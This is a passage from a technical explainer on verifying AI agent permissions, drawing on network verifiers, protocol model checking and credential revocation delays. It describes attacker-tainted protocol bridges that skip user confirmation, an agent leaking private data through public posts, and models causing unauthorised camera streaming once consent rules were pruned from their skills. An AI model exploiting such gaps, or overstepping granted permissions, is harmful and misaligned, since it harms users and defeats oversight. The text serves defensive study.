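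Their tool, AgentConform, starts from the protocols' documents. For MCP, Zheng and Zhang extracted 37 clauses from eight documents and recorded whether each was a requirement or a recommendation. They turned the clauses into a structured list of possible steps and labelled each step as normal behaviour, an accident such as an expired credential, or an attack. They then converted the list into a model in TLA+, a language for describing systems that change over time, and used a model checker to search it for violations. The models have only two or three agents and two capabilities, and Zheng and Zhang acknowledge that a property that holds in them might fail in a larger system.

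For the combined models, they joined two protocols through a bridge and added variables that record whether an attack has tainted the bridge and whether the bridge has forwarded a credential from one side to the other. They built five such models with 21 properties, and the checker found violations of 20. In one pattern, a tool protocol asks the user to confirm a sensitive operation, but the bridge can request the same operation through a second protocol that has no confirmation step, so nobody asks the user even though both protocols work as specified. Zheng and Zhang identify the bridge as a confused deputy. The worst results came from tool servers that pass requests to other tool servers, where all five properties failed.

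Much of the result, 20 violations out of 21, follows from how Zheng and Zhang model the bridge. No protocol specifies what a bridge must do, so the modelled bridge has few safeguards, and an attacker who taints it can do almost anything that the properties forbid. A company's actual bridge might filter messages or ask for confirmation itself. The violations therefore show that the specifications allow an unsafe bridge, but not that the bridges in use are unsafe. Zheng and Zhang also stress that analysing the protocols one at a time would have revealed none of the 20. This is true, but expected for properties that concern a bridge, since the separate models don't contain one. They have a category for violations that are only artefacts of a model, but don't report whether any of the 20 belong in it.

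Zheng and Zhang have tested live software only for single protocols. AgentConform can convert a violation into a sequence of real calls, and they ran 42 tests against the standard software for two protocols and some official servers. They report that these tests confirmed violations but don't say how many. One problem they name is that MCP's reference software did not sanitise the output of tools, although the specification requires servers to do so. They have postponed live confirmation of the findings on combined protocols until the affected developers have had time to respond. An operator who already runs a bridge can test the confirmation problem directly by taking a harmless request that would need confirmation under the first protocol and sending it through the second.

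## Network verifiers and the devices they model

AWS could correct its model of access decisions because it owns the engine that makes them. A company that models somebody else's service has to rely on documentation and experiments. Developers of network verifiers are in the same position, since most of the routers they model run closed software from Cisco, Juniper, Arista and other vendors. They also prove properties much like the ones a permission checker proves, such as "no packet from zone 10 reaches zone 51". They have published a record of how their models went wrong.

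### Forwarding tables and configurations

A router handles each packet according to its forwarding table, which lists ranges of destination addresses with an instruction for each. If several ranges contain the packet's destination, the router follows the instruction for the narrowest one. Some routers also have access lists, which block packets by address or type.

Engineers write the access lists and the router configurations, but the routers usually compute the forwarding tables by announcing to each other which addresses they can reach. These announcements, called routes, follow protocols such as the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP).

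A verifier can work from forwarding tables or from configurations. If it collects the tables from running routers, it needs little modeling of routing protocols, because the routers have already computed the tables, but any error it finds is already in the live network. If it works from configurations, engineers can check a change before they deploy it, but the verifier has to predict the tables, which requires a model of the router software.

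Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, describe how Batfish, a widely used verifier, gets from configuration text to a verdict:

1. It translates every router's configuration from the vendor's own syntax into a common format.
2. It simulates the exchange of routes until nothing changes any more, which gives a forwarding table for each router. This stage also needs a description of the environment, meaning which links are up and which routes outside networks announce.
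3. It follows sets of packets through the tables and access lists to see where they can end up.
4. If the property fails, it shows an example packet with the table entries and rules that the packet met on its way.

As an example of the third stage, suppose all possible TCP packets enter a router. The router's table sends those for 10.0.3.0/24 out through a port whose access list allows only SSH, the remote login protocol. The set of packets that leaves through this port is then all SSH packets for 10.0.3.0/24. Batfish stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that encodes a formula over the bits of the packet header, so it never has to list packets individually. On the largest network that Brown and colleagues tested, with 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes, running all the stages and a hundred queries took about five minutes.

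The third stage's search covers every packet, but it uses a table from the second stage, which simulates one environment with a hand-written model of how routers behave. If that model produces a wrong table, the search will prove properties of a table that no router has.

### A protected zone that was open

In *Metha*, Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues give an example where this leads to a false verdict. Several zones connect to a shared backbone. Zone 51 contains critical infrastructure at 200.51.0.0/24, and no other zone should be able to reach it. The router at the border of each zone therefore has an access list that blocks packets for those addresses, except in zone 10, where somebody forgot to add it.

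Zone 10's border router also has a line left over from an earlier configuration, "aggregate-address 128.0.0.0 128.0.0.0". This line makes the router announce a summary route for the upper half of all internet addresses, provided it has learned at least one narrower route in that half through BGP. The announcement attracts traffic for the whole range, including addresses the router can't reach, so the router also adds a null route, a table entry that drops any packet in the range for which it has no narrower entry.

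Zone 10's router had no BGP route in that half, so the leftover line did nothing. But it did have a route there from another source, and Batfish wrongly counted that one:

| Zone 10's border router | In Batfish's model | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for 0.0.0.0/0 (all addresses) | send to the backbone | send to the backbone |
| Entry for 128.0.0.0/1 (the upper half) | drop | none |
| A packet for 200.51.0.7 | dropped | reaches zone 51 |

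In the model, the null route is narrower than the entry for all addresses, so it applies to every packet bound for zone 51. Batfish reported that zone 51 was isolated, although anyone in zone 10 could reach it.

A null route works like a deny rule with a condition, and Batfish treated the condition as met when it wasn't. This error is unsafe because the model shows traffic as blocked when the real network may forward it. In the model, zone 10 can't reach the upper half of the internet's addresses, so an engineer who checked whether it could reach an ordinary address there would have got an unexpected "no" and noticed the mistake.

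Batfish also made the opposite mistake, modelling too few dropped packets. In another example from Birkner and colleagues, a router deliberately drops traffic for 200.0.0.0/20, but a stray command makes it announce that route to its neighbours, which then send it their traffic for those addresses. Batfish had implemented only part of Cisco's rule about which routes the command covers, so its model left out the announcement, and it wrongly reported that every other router could reach the whole internet. Since the model sometimes dropped too many packets and sometimes too few, users couldn't treat it as consistently cautious for either kind of property.

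### Testing the verifiers

Birkner and colleagues found both mistakes with Metha, a program that tests network verifiers. Metha generates configurations, gives them to the verifier and to virtual machines running real Cisco or Juniper software, and compares the resulting routing tables. AWS tests Cedar in much the same way, but AWS has the source code of both programs it compares.

The difficulty is choosing the configurations, as there are far too many to try. Metha reduces each numerical setting to three values, its minimum, its maximum and one in between. It then picks a set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For example, three features that can each be on or off have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

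| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | off | off | off |
| Test 2 | off | on | on |
| Test 3 | on | off | on |
| Test 4 | on | on | off |

When the tables differ, Metha switches features off and repeats the test until it has the smallest configuration that still shows the difference. This took 14 extra tests on average.

In one comparison, Metha found 20 bugs in Batfish with 1,794 tests, while randomly written configurations exposed only 3. Random configurations were grammatical but often made no sense, for instance because two neighbouring routers had the wrong addresses for each other and so never exchanged a route. Over several days of testing, Metha found 62 bugs in three tools:

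| Tool | Bugs | Crash or error | Silent | Confirmed by the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batfish | 29 | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| NV | 30 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| C-BGP | 3 | 0 | 3 | not reported |

The 52 silent bugs are the serious ones because the tool returns a normal-looking answer from a wrong model. One of them could make a router that is still carrying traffic appear free of it, and therefore safe to restart.

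The count of 62 bugs may be somewhat too high, because Metha can't determine whether two differences with different triggers have the same underlying cause. A bug also matters only to networks that use the affected feature. But Metha may also have missed bugs, because it compared only routing tables, on small test networks, and guaranteed coverage only for pairs of settings. It was unlikely to find a bug that needs three unusual settings at once.

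### Where the models go wrong

Brown and colleagues, who develop Batfish, say most of their errors of this kind came from router behaviour that no vendor had documented. For example, a configuration may tell a router to filter a neighbour's routes with a policy that doesn't exist, perhaps because of a typo. The router might accept all the routes or reject them all, and the vendor hasn't documented which. People often blame such errors on new versions of router software that interpret an old command differently, but Brown and colleagues say they rarely met this problem.

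The answer can also depend on the vendor. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, built its own verifier, Hoyan, for the network that connects its data centres. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage*, use the term "vendor-specific behaviour" for cases in which manufacturers implement the same feature differently. One of their examples is the command "remove-private-AS". A BGP route carries a list of the networks it has passed through, some of which have private numbers that should not appear outside. One vendor's routers remove all the private numbers, while another's stop at the first public one:

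```
Route as received:     65001  65002  300  65003      (300 is public)
Vendor A announces:    300
Vendor B announces:    300  65003
```

Routers prefer shorter lists, so this small difference can change the path that traffic takes several routers away. Before Hoyan's developers modelled such behaviour, its predictions were less than 60% accurate for 79% of address ranges.

Mistakes can also enter through the data that a model receives. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *New Evolution of Hoyan*, classified the causes of inaccurate predictions that they identified over about six months:

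| Source of the inaccuracy | Share |
|---|---|
| Monitoring data (missing routes, outdated topology, wrong traffic volumes) | 53.9% |
| Preparing the input (including misread configurations) | 19.2% |
| The simulation itself (bugs, vendor-specific behaviour, unsupported features, timing) | 19.2% |
| Unknown | 7.7% |

By then Hoyan had been in use for several years and its developers had fixed many errors in the simulation, so simulation errors would probably make up a larger share of a newer tool's problems. Still, more than half of Hoyan's problems came from inaccurate information about the network, which improving the simulation would not have fixed.

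*Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, is more critical of modelling. Two thirds of the 30 network engineers surveyed for the paper had heard of network verification, and 30% had tried it. Among those familiar with the tools, 74% named missing support for the features they used as a main obstacle. Over seven years, users had filed more than 800 issues about Batfish's network model and its reading of configurations. When Krentsel and colleagues gave Batfish 1,500 configurations from Google's network in 2025, it parsed none of them.

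This is strong evidence that Batfish can't be used on Google's network, but weaker evidence that its verdicts are wrong. A tool that fails to read a configuration returns no verdict, so it can't return a wrong one. The 800 issues include crashes, and popular tools attract more reports. The survey was also small, and its participants came from online forums and personal contacts.

In a smaller but more worrying experiment in the same paper, Krentsel and colleagues connected three Arista routers in a line. They configured one port with its address on the line before "no switchport", the command that turns on routing. Real Arista software accepts the lines in either order. Batfish modeled a port as having no address until routing is on, so it ignored the address and wrongly reported that the second router could not reach the first. Somebody who wanted the two routers kept apart would have taken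 this report as proof that they were, and would have had no reason to investigate it.

### Outages that verification did not prevent

An accurate model doesn't help if nobody specifies the property that matters. In *Putting network verification to good use*, Beckett and Mahajan say they know of major outages at organisations that made robust use of verification. The properties those organisations had written left critical parts of their networks untested. The paper gives no details, but Yuan and colleagues describe two cases at Alibaba.

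In one case, an operator wanted to move traffic for a list of IPv6 address ranges from one internet provider to another. Hoyan proved that the listed ranges would move as intended. It also reported that the change would overload the links to the new provider, which was odd for such a short list. The operator then added a second property, that routes for all other ranges should stay the same, and it failed. The configuration used the command "ip-prefix" instead of "ipv6-prefix". On that vendor's routers, "ip-prefix" checks only the older kind of internet address, which IPv6 was designed to replace, and lets every IPv6 range through, so all of them would have moved.

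In the other case, the operator correctly described what a change should do but left out "others do not change", and nothing drew attention to the omission. Hoyan verified the change against that description, but the change altered other routes and had to be rolled back. Hoyan's developers now use heuristics to help operators write properties, such as adding this one by default.

Beckett and Mahajan propose measuring how much of a network a set of properties tests. Their measure is the share of facts in the configuration, such as a port's address or a line in an access list, that the tests cover. A test covers a fact if it reads the fact itself or something the verifier derived from it, such as an entry in a forwarding table.

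A coverage report on the company's six-line permission model would have shown that the two properties cover half of it. Property W, that every write needs the token, depends on line 6. Property R, that only the agent can read the private repository, depends on lines 1 and 4. Neither covers line 3, which lets anybody post in the public repository, and the agent leaked private data by posting in public. The report wouldn't have revealed the leak, but it would have shown that no property covered public posts. A coverage report also can't show whether the properties that do cover a line are the right ones.

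### Comparing the model with the live network

Alibaba kept its model and set up a routine for correcting it. Every day Hoyan simulates the current network and compares the predicted routes and traffic loads with those the monitoring systems record. Because these systems miss some routes, Hoyan also queries the routers directly about the most important address ranges. Engineers then trace each difference to its cause and correct the model or the monitoring.

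In one case, Hoyan predicted that a router would split its traffic between two equally good routes, but the real router used only one. The vendor's routers treated the internal cost of a route as zero if it ran through a certain kind of tunnel, so the router preferred that route. Other vendors confirmed that their routers don't do this. Yuan and colleagues list 16 newly discovered behaviours of this sort. By 2025 they trusted the model enough to use it to find faults in the vendors' products. After a change, operators compare the live network with Hoyan's prediction.

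Yuan and colleagues report that the share of Alibaba's network incidents caused by misconfiguration fell from 56% to 5%, and that Hoyan contributed to the drop. The remaining 5% involve settings that Hoyan doesn't cover. A share can also fall because other kinds of incident become more common, and a company that invests in a verifier probably improves its other procedures too. Ye and colleagues gave a more direct figure in 2020, reporting that the rate of incidents triggered by network updates had dropped by more than half in Hoyan's second year. Together, these figures are good evidence that an imperfect model can prevent a lot of harm if somebody keeps checking it.

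Birkner and colleagues point out that the daily comparison tests only the situations that occur in Alibaba's network. It can't show how a router would treat a configuration that nobody has deployed yet. Metha tests how routers treat such configurations.

### Running the vendors' own software

Another way to avoid errors in a model of router software is to run the software itself. Microsoft did this with CrystalNet, an emulator that loads production configurations into real router software on ordinary servers and can emulate thousands of devices within minutes. Microsoft's engineers used it daily to rehearse changes, according to Liu, Zhu and colleagues in *CrystalNet* (2017).

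Bugs in routers, other network equipment and management tools caused 36% of Microsoft's outages over two years, according to The Register's *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (2017). Hardware failures caused 29%, configuration errors 27% and human errors such as mistyping 6%. A verifier that assumes routers work correctly can help with the configuration errors and perhaps some of the mistyping, but it can't predict a bug in a router.

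Alibaba's engineers decided against relying on emulation because, in 2020, they could not get emulation software from every vendor for every model they used, and emulating one data centre cost around $100 an hour. Krentsel and colleagues argue that these obstacles have mostly gone, since all the major vendors now offer virtual versions of their routers. They ran 60 emulated routers on a single server and 1,000 on a cluster of 17 machines. A replica of part of Google's network, with 30 routers and millions of routes, took 12 to 17 minutes to start up and about three more to settle.

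The proposed method, "model-free verification", combines router emulation with Batfish's exhaustive search. The emulated routers compute their forwarding tables, and Batfish then examines every packet that could pass through them. This preserves the vendors' quirks and can also expose faults that arise when different vendors' routers interact. On Google's network, one vendor's router once sent an unusual but valid route announcement that crashed another vendor's routing software, causing a partial outage.

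The name is slightly exaggerated, because the search engine still models how packets pass through the tables, and the emulation runs on ordinary processors rather than the routers' special hardware. Krentsel and colleagues mention a router whose hardware failed to store the entries its software had computed, a fault that emulation would have missed.

The main drawback is that each run covers a single environment. To check that a network with 1,000 links survives any one failure, an engineer needs 1,000 runs. Checking every pair of simultaneous failures takes 499,500 runs, which at three minutes each would take almost three years if done one after another. The outcome can also depend on the order in which messages arrive, and each run shows only one order.

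A model can deal with all the failures together. As it simulates a route, Hoyan attaches a formula for the links that must be up. In an example from Ye and colleagues, router A announces a route that can reach C directly over link 1, or through B over links 2 and 3. From C it continues to D over link 4:

```
D has a route to A  if and only if
    link 4 is up  and  (link 1 is up  or  links 2 and 3 are both up)
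```

This one line replaces sixteen emulations, one for each combination of working and broken links, and shows that D depends entirely on link 4. Emulation is more faithful for the environment it runs, while a proof from a model covers far more environments but is only as reliable as the model. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and still consider models useful for wide searches.

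### A coding agent that repairs the model

Protogeros and colleagues accept the need for a model but think that people should stop writing it by hand. When the model behaves differently from a trusted simulator or emulator, their 2026 system gives the discrepancy to an AI coding agent as a counterexample. The agent edits the model, and the system reruns every earlier test to check that the edit hasn't broken anything. Once all the tests pass, a second agent reads the new code and proposes scenarios that might make it fail. The loop ends when the second agent can't come up with any more scenarios.

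An agent added each of three routing features to a verifier of about 3,000 lines, once with Claude Opus 4.8 and once with Claude Sonnet 5. All six runs ended with every test passing and cost $19 to $42 each. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed on all three features. For route reflection, the agents at first followed the published standard, but the reference software compared two properties of a route in the opposite order. The agents discovered this from the counterexamples and changed the verifier's model to match the software.

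In most runs, a model that had passed all the existing tests failed some of the newly invented ones. Protogeros and colleagues concede that they cannot tell how far "the test generator ran out of ideas" is from "no counterexample exists". They also left out networks that can settle into more than one state. A correct model may also be too slow to use. One version of a feature could not finish a query about 18 routers within 20 minutes, while another took 0.16 seconds. The agent fixed the slow version after a general instruction to make it scale.

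For two of the three features, the reference was Batfish, not real router software. Only the third feature, a way of running private networks over shared equipment, used emulated routers as its reference. Using Batfish was reasonable for a first experiment, but a model that agrees perfectly with Batfish also reproduces any mistakes Batfish makes. The results show that an agent can make a model match a given reference for very little money, but a company would still have to check that the reference matches its own network.

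### Violations that nobody cares about

Covering every case also has a cost for the people who read the results. Brown and colleagues give the example of an engineer who asks whether host A can always reach service B. Batfish finds three kinds of packet that can't get through:

- packets with a forged sender address, which the first switch drops
- packets from a port number reserved for system programs, which a firewall blocks
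- packets marked as replies to a connection that B never opened

All three violations can occur on the real network, so the property as stated is false. But the network is working as intended, and a long list of such violations can hide a real fault. Engineers could exclude these cases by writing a more exact property, but Brown and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect this, because many of the cases result from default settings or from equipment that somebody else manages.

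Batfish now narrows the search by default. When checking whether hosts can communicate, it considers only the interfaces that face hosts or the outside world, and only sender addresses that could plausibly occur there. When it finds a violation, it also shows a similar packet that gets through. If the two differ only in port number, the engineer can see where to look.

The narrower search makes reports easier to read, but a "no violation" result then covers fewer packets. Leaving out forged packets does little harm when checking whether the network works, since few people need them to arrive, but an attacker trying to break isolation may send them. Batfish therefore uses different defaults for security questions, and users can override them, but someone who reads only the verdict may not know which packets it covers.

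### What carries over to agent permissions

Permission models have almost the same problem with undocumented behaviour. A company that models GitHub or a mail service has to decide what happens when a rule refers to a deleted group or when two settings conflict, and the documentation may not cover it. The network engineers' experience suggests trying such cases on the real service before encoding them. It also suggests pairing each "no agent can" property with a check that the agent can still do its work, because a model that wrongly refuses everything would satisfy the property but fail the check. The default property "others do not change" is just as useful when somebody edits an access policy, and AWS's tools for comparing two policies can already check it. Outdated lists of tokens, group members and repositories can cause trouble similar to Alibaba's with monitoring data.

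Other difficulties arise because routers compute their tables together, so one vendor's quirk can affect decisions elsewhere, and the result may depend on timing or a broken link. GitHub, by contrast, decides whether to accept a token without negotiating with the company's mail server. A checker for access policies can therefore reason about a request without first simulating an exchange of messages, which makes it much easier to prove properties of all requests. Differences between implementations of a standard still matter for agents that use many tool servers, since each developer may interpret the rules for tokens differently.

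Emulation is harder to use for hosted services, because a company usually can't run its own copy of one as it can with the software that router vendors supply. It can instead open a test account, which uses the real service and is therefore at least as faithful as an emulated router. But like emulation, a test account shows only how the system responds to the individual requests someone tries.

Most of the network failures described here were accidents, so Alibaba's daily comparison is more reassuring for a network than it would be for an agent. A model that has been right about everything in normal operation will probably be right about tomorrow's traffic. But an attacker who controls what an agent reads can steer it towards requests that never occur in normal operation, so deliberately unusual tests like Metha's seem the better method for agent permissions. For instance, the company's logs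 won't show how GitHub treats a token whose owner has left the organisation until somebody tries to use one.

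## Permissions that change after the check

A checker works from policies, tokens and group lists collected at one moment, so even if its model of the service is perfect, its verdict holds only for that moment. If the data was collected at 9:00, "safe" means at best that the real system could not produce any forbidden behaviour at 9:00. By the time the agent acts, five minutes or a week later, the system may allow behaviours that the checker never examined.

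A model can include changes as steps, as the access matrix does with its commands, and a proof can then cover every state those steps lead to. But the proof covers only the changes included in the model, and it holds only if they happen the way the model describes. For example, the access matrix treats deleting a right as immediate, but there is usually a delay before a key deleted from a cloud service stops working.

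### A deleted key that still works

A large cloud service keeps copies of its access rules on many servers. A change reaches some copies before others, and a server that hasn't received it continues to apply the old rule. Engineers call this eventual consistency, meaning that the copies will eventually agree but with no guarantee of when. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* attributes the delay partly to the time it takes to send data between servers and regions and to caches, which may reuse an old answer until it expires.

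Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured how long one common kind of credential keeps working after deletion. In each of ten trials, Leon created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last accepted request came between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. Until then, only some requests succeeded. One minute after deletion, the success rate was 79% in one trial and 5% in another. Even at 5%, a thief who sends four requests a second gets one through about every five seconds.

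Other changes take anything from seconds to hours:

| Change | Time until it takes full effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an AWS access key | about 4 seconds | Eduard Agavriloae, cited by Leon |
| Deleting a Google service account key | about 5 seconds | Leon |
| Deleting a new-style Gemini key | about 1 minute | Leon |
| Editing a Google Cloud policy | typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer | Google Cloud |
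| Deleting a Google API key | about 8 to 23 minutes | Leon |
| Changing a Google group's membership | typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer | Google Cloud |

Agavriloae showed that a thief could use an AWS key to create new credentials within four seconds of the key's deletion, and so keep access after the original key stopped working.

Google told users in its deletion dialog that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests". According to Leon, Google first closed the report as "won't fix", then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a P0 bug, its most urgent category.

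A model in which deletion is instant leaves out some of what the holder of a deleted key can do. It is more cautious to treat the key as live for some time after deletion, and Leon recommends 30 minutes for Google API keys. That is a sensible working rule, but ten trials can't establish a maximum, and a faster attacker might find a longer window. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives no maximum for policy changes either, since its estimates end with "or longer".

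### Old and new rules at once

Switching between two safe configurations can create an unsafe period. Suppose the company keeps a private store and a public one on Google Cloud. Members of one group can read the private store, and members of another can post to the public one. No agent should be able to do both. An administrator moves an agent from the first group to the second. The old and new configurations both satisfy the property, so a checker will pass them. But Google Cloud notes that adding someone to a group generally propagates faster than removing them, so the agent may be able to read and post for several minutes, potentially hours.

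The administrator can avoid the overlap by removing the agent first, confirming that it has lost access, and only then adding it to the posters. But the agent may still have notes on what it read. Wei and Xiong point out that revoking read access doesn't take back information that has already got out.

Network verifiers have a similar problem while routers are updating. Suppose routers A and B can both deliver packets to a server. Under the old forwarding tables, A sends packets through B, and under the new ones, B sends them through A.

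| | B's old table: deliver | B's new table: send to A |
|---|---|---|
| **A's old table: send to B** | packets arrive | packets loop between A and B |
| **A's new table: deliver** | packets arrive | packets arrive |

If both routers have updated but A's new table hasn't reached the verifier, the verifier combines A's old table with B's new one and reports a loop that doesn't exist. Late data can also hide a real loop. If the new configuration is faulty and A still sends to B, the live network loops, but a verifier that still has B's old table will report that every packet arrives.

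*Flash* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing verifiers either waited for every router's table, which could take a long time, or used tables that might come from different network states and risked a wrong result. Its verifier requires every update to carry an "epoch" tag identifying the network state from which the router computed its table, and it reasons only about tables from the same epoch. It can report some faults early, because if two up-to-date routers send a packet back and forth, no other router's table can break the loop. To prove that there is no loop anywhere, it generally has to wait for more tables.

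The tags keep the verifier from mixing old and new data, but the routers themselves can still be in a mixed state, and packets sent during that time can loop. Neither the old epoch's verdict nor the new one's covers those packets. A permission checker that downloads policies, group lists and tokens one after another can also mix old and new data, and would need something like the tags to detect this.

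### Keys that gained powers

A credential can also become more powerful without changing. For years Google told developers that API keys for services such as Maps were not secrets. A key mostly identified which project to bill, and Google's instructions for Maps had developers paste it into the public code of a web page. Then Google introduced the Gemini API, which accepted the same keys as authorization to use a project's AI services.

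Leon describes how this went wrong in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. A developer publishes a Maps key on a web page. Perhaps three years later, a colleague enables Gemini on the same project for an internal prototype. Anyone who copies the key from the page can now read the files and cached material that the project has stored through Gemini, and can run up its bill. Nobody has edited the key, and Google has sent no warning.

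The cause is clear if we write down what a key opens:

```
services the key opens at time t
    =  services its owner restricted it to
       ∩  services enabled in the project at time t       (∩: in both sets)
```

By default, owners restricted a key to nothing in particular, so the first set contained every service and the key opened whatever the project had enabled. A checker that recorded "this key opens Maps" would have been right on the day and wrong after the colleague's change. If the owner restricts the key to Maps, the result can never include Gemini, whatever anybody enables later. A proof that relies on the restriction therefore lasts longer than one that relies on the current list of enabled services. (It still depends on what Google counts as part of Maps.)

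Leon searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google, which had published one of its keys by February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Google at first called the behaviour intended, but reclassified it as a bug in December 2025 after seeing examples from its own websites.

Google fixed the problem in stages. On 7 May 2026 it began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been dormant, and on 19 June the Gemini API stopped accepting any unrestricted key. Google cited the risk of unauthorised use and unexpected bills. Keys created in Google's AI Studio are now "auth keys", which belong to a service account and give access only to Gemini by default. Google planned to reject all the older, standard keys in September 2026, according to its documentation. Truffle Security's *Google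 Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) accepts that this addresses the core problem. It also relays developers' reports of large bills, including $82,000 within 48 hours of a key's theft, though it doesn't establish that the stolen key was an old Maps key.

### Tools and skills that change under the same name

An agent's tools can change in the same way. Suppose the company approves a tool called "post_comment", which takes a repository and some text and posts a comment. A later release also sends a copy of the text to the developer's own server. The tool's name and parameters are the same, so its line in the permission model is the same, and the checker returns the same verdict. Wei and Xiong warn that tools change their behaviour without changing their signature, and propose re-checking a tool's declared effects whenever its version changes. This works if the developer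 changes the version number. When the tool runs on somebody else's server, the company may be unable to see that the code has changed.

The company can also remove a safeguard itself. A skill is a bundle of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A skill for streaming a home camera might explain the camera's commands and require that everyone affected currently consents. When a more capable model arrives, maintainers delete the instructions it no longer needs and test whether it still completes its tasks. If everyone consents in every test, deleting the consent rule won't change the results.

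Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, tried this with twelve skills and four models, mostly in a simulated environment. They tested each clause by deleting it, and made the deletion permanent if the agent still completed authorised tasks about as often as before. This removed 94.5% to 97.9% of the clauses, and 31 of the 48 pruned skills ended up empty. Zhan and colleagues then repeated the same requests with one condition false, such as consent withdrawn, and counted how often the forbidden effect occurred:

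| Unauthorised effects in 108 attempts | Full skill | Pruned skill | Pruned, with conditions restored to the prompt | Pruned, with a check just before the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.6 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma4:31b | 36 | 108 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8:27b | 2 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

All twelve skills caused some unauthorised effects after pruning. The deletion procedure was deliberately aggressive, and a careful maintainer would probably keep a line about consent. But the tests didn't require that line, so an automatic pruning tool could delete it. If the permission model still contains the original skill's consent rule, a checker will keep proving that the camera never streams without consent, even after the line is deleted from the skill.

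The check just before the action was ordinary software that compared the request with the policy. It stopped every unauthorised effect, but with it in place GPT-5.6-sol completed too few authorised tasks to pass the trial. A version that combined the check with a short text about the agent's responsibilities passed for all four models, though it only just met the task-completion requirement.

### Two agents and one budget

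Some permissions change because agents use them. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100, and each has an $80 payment to make. Each agent reads the remaining budget, pays if the budget covers the payment, and records what is left.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Recorded budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads $100 | | $100 |
| 2 | | reads $100 | $100 |
| 3 | pays $80 | | $100 |
| 4 | | pays $80 | $100 |
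| 5 | writes $20 | | $20 |
| 6 | | writes $20 | $20 |

Suppose two agents share a $100 budget, and each one reads the balance, pays $80 if the balance covers it, and records the new balance. If both read the balance before either records a payment, they spend $160 and the record shows $20 left, even though each payment was within the limit that the agent had read. The two sequences of three steps can interleave in 20 ways, and the agents stay within budget only in the two where one agent finishes before the other starts. Tests that run one agent at a time cover only those two.

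An atomic reservation prevents this. "Atomic" means nothing else can happen between the parts of a step, so no agent can read the budget while another is partway through changing it.

```
reserve x:   if spent + held + x ≤ 100,  add x to held and answer "yes"
             otherwise answer "no"
settle x:    take x from held and add it to spent
release x:   take x from held
```

Reserving, settling and releasing money are each atomic operations, and an agent must reserve an amount before paying it. If the limit is $100 and agent 1 has reserved $80, agent 2 can't reserve another $80, because the total would be $160. The limit holds for any number of agents because the total of spent and held money starts at $0, reserving can't take it above $100, settling leaves it the same, and releasing lowers it. Wei and Xiong state this result for their own model of agent permissions, on the explicit condition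 that reservations are atomic.

The proof also assumes that every payment matches a reservation and that "spent" is accurate. Both assumptions can fail when the payment service doesn't reply, because the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. If it releases the $80 and the payment did go through, the two agents can still spend $160 between them. Keeping the $80 on hold until the service confirms the outcome is safer because it protects the limit, though the money may be unavailable for a while. If the agent retries, it should reuse the same reference number, provided the service recognises repeats.

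### What each remedy assumes

The company can run the checker again whenever something changes. AWS's custom policy checks do this before a new policy takes effect, so an unsafe edit never goes live. Rechecking works only if every relevant change triggers it. An edit to a policy is an obvious trigger, but enabling Gemini on a project that also has a Maps key is not, and an outside tool developer may not announce a change at all. A scheduled check catches some of these changes, but if it runs once a day, an unsafe configuration can last almost a day before anyone finds out.

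Short-lived credentials limit how long an outdated permission can last. A signed token can carry its own expiry time, so each server can reject an expired token without waiting for news of a deletion. This assumes that the servers check the expiry time, that their clocks roughly agree, and that the issuer of the next token uses current rules. If news that an agent has lost access takes 7 minutes to reach the issuer, and tokens last 10 minutes, the agent can keep its access for up to 17 minutes. Deleting a long-lived key after a few minutes doesn't have the same effect, because the delay Leon measured starts only when the key is deleted. A short lifetime also doesn't help much if the holder can use the token to create a longer-lived one.

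Checking each request at the moment of use avoids relying on an old verdict, but the check needs current facts and must cover every route to the effect. Zhan and colleagues state openly that they assume every route is covered. They froze the state of the environment before the model read its instructions, so the facts couldn't go out of date, and they didn't test what happens if a resident withdraws consent while the agent is deciding. The check and the action must also happen as one step. Otherwise, a gateway in front of a service can approve a request just before somebody revokes the permission, and the service will still carry it out. The service that holds the data is in the best position to combine the two, as the reservation does for the budget.

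Checking permissions at the moment of use still doesn't replace checking the policy itself. If a colleague makes the private store public by mistake, the service will compare every request with the current policy and let strangers in, because the policy now allows it.

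## Proved properties that meant less than they seemed to

Suppose a proof shows that strangers can read only what the company has labelled public. If a colleague makes the private store public by mistake, the proof still holds, because the label changed along with the access. The model can be accurate and up to date, and the proof correct, but the property doesn't express what the company wanted. A similar weakness in a theorem about military computers started an argument in the 1980s.

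### Labels that anyone could lower

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, wanted to certify that no unauthorised access to information could occur inside a computer, and they insisted on certainty rather than good odds. Their model consists of subjects (running programs) and objects (such as files), each with a security level such as "unclassified" or "secret". A state of the system records the levels, an access matrix, and which subjects are currently accessing which objects. In the finished model, two rules do most of the work of defining a secure state. Slightly simplified, they are:

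```
No reading up:     a subject may read an object only if
                   the subject's level is at least as high as the object's
No writing down:   a subject may write to an object only if
                   the object's level is at least as high as the subject's
```

The second rule stops a program that has read a secret file from copying it into an unclassified one. A third rule requires the access matrix to permit each access as well.

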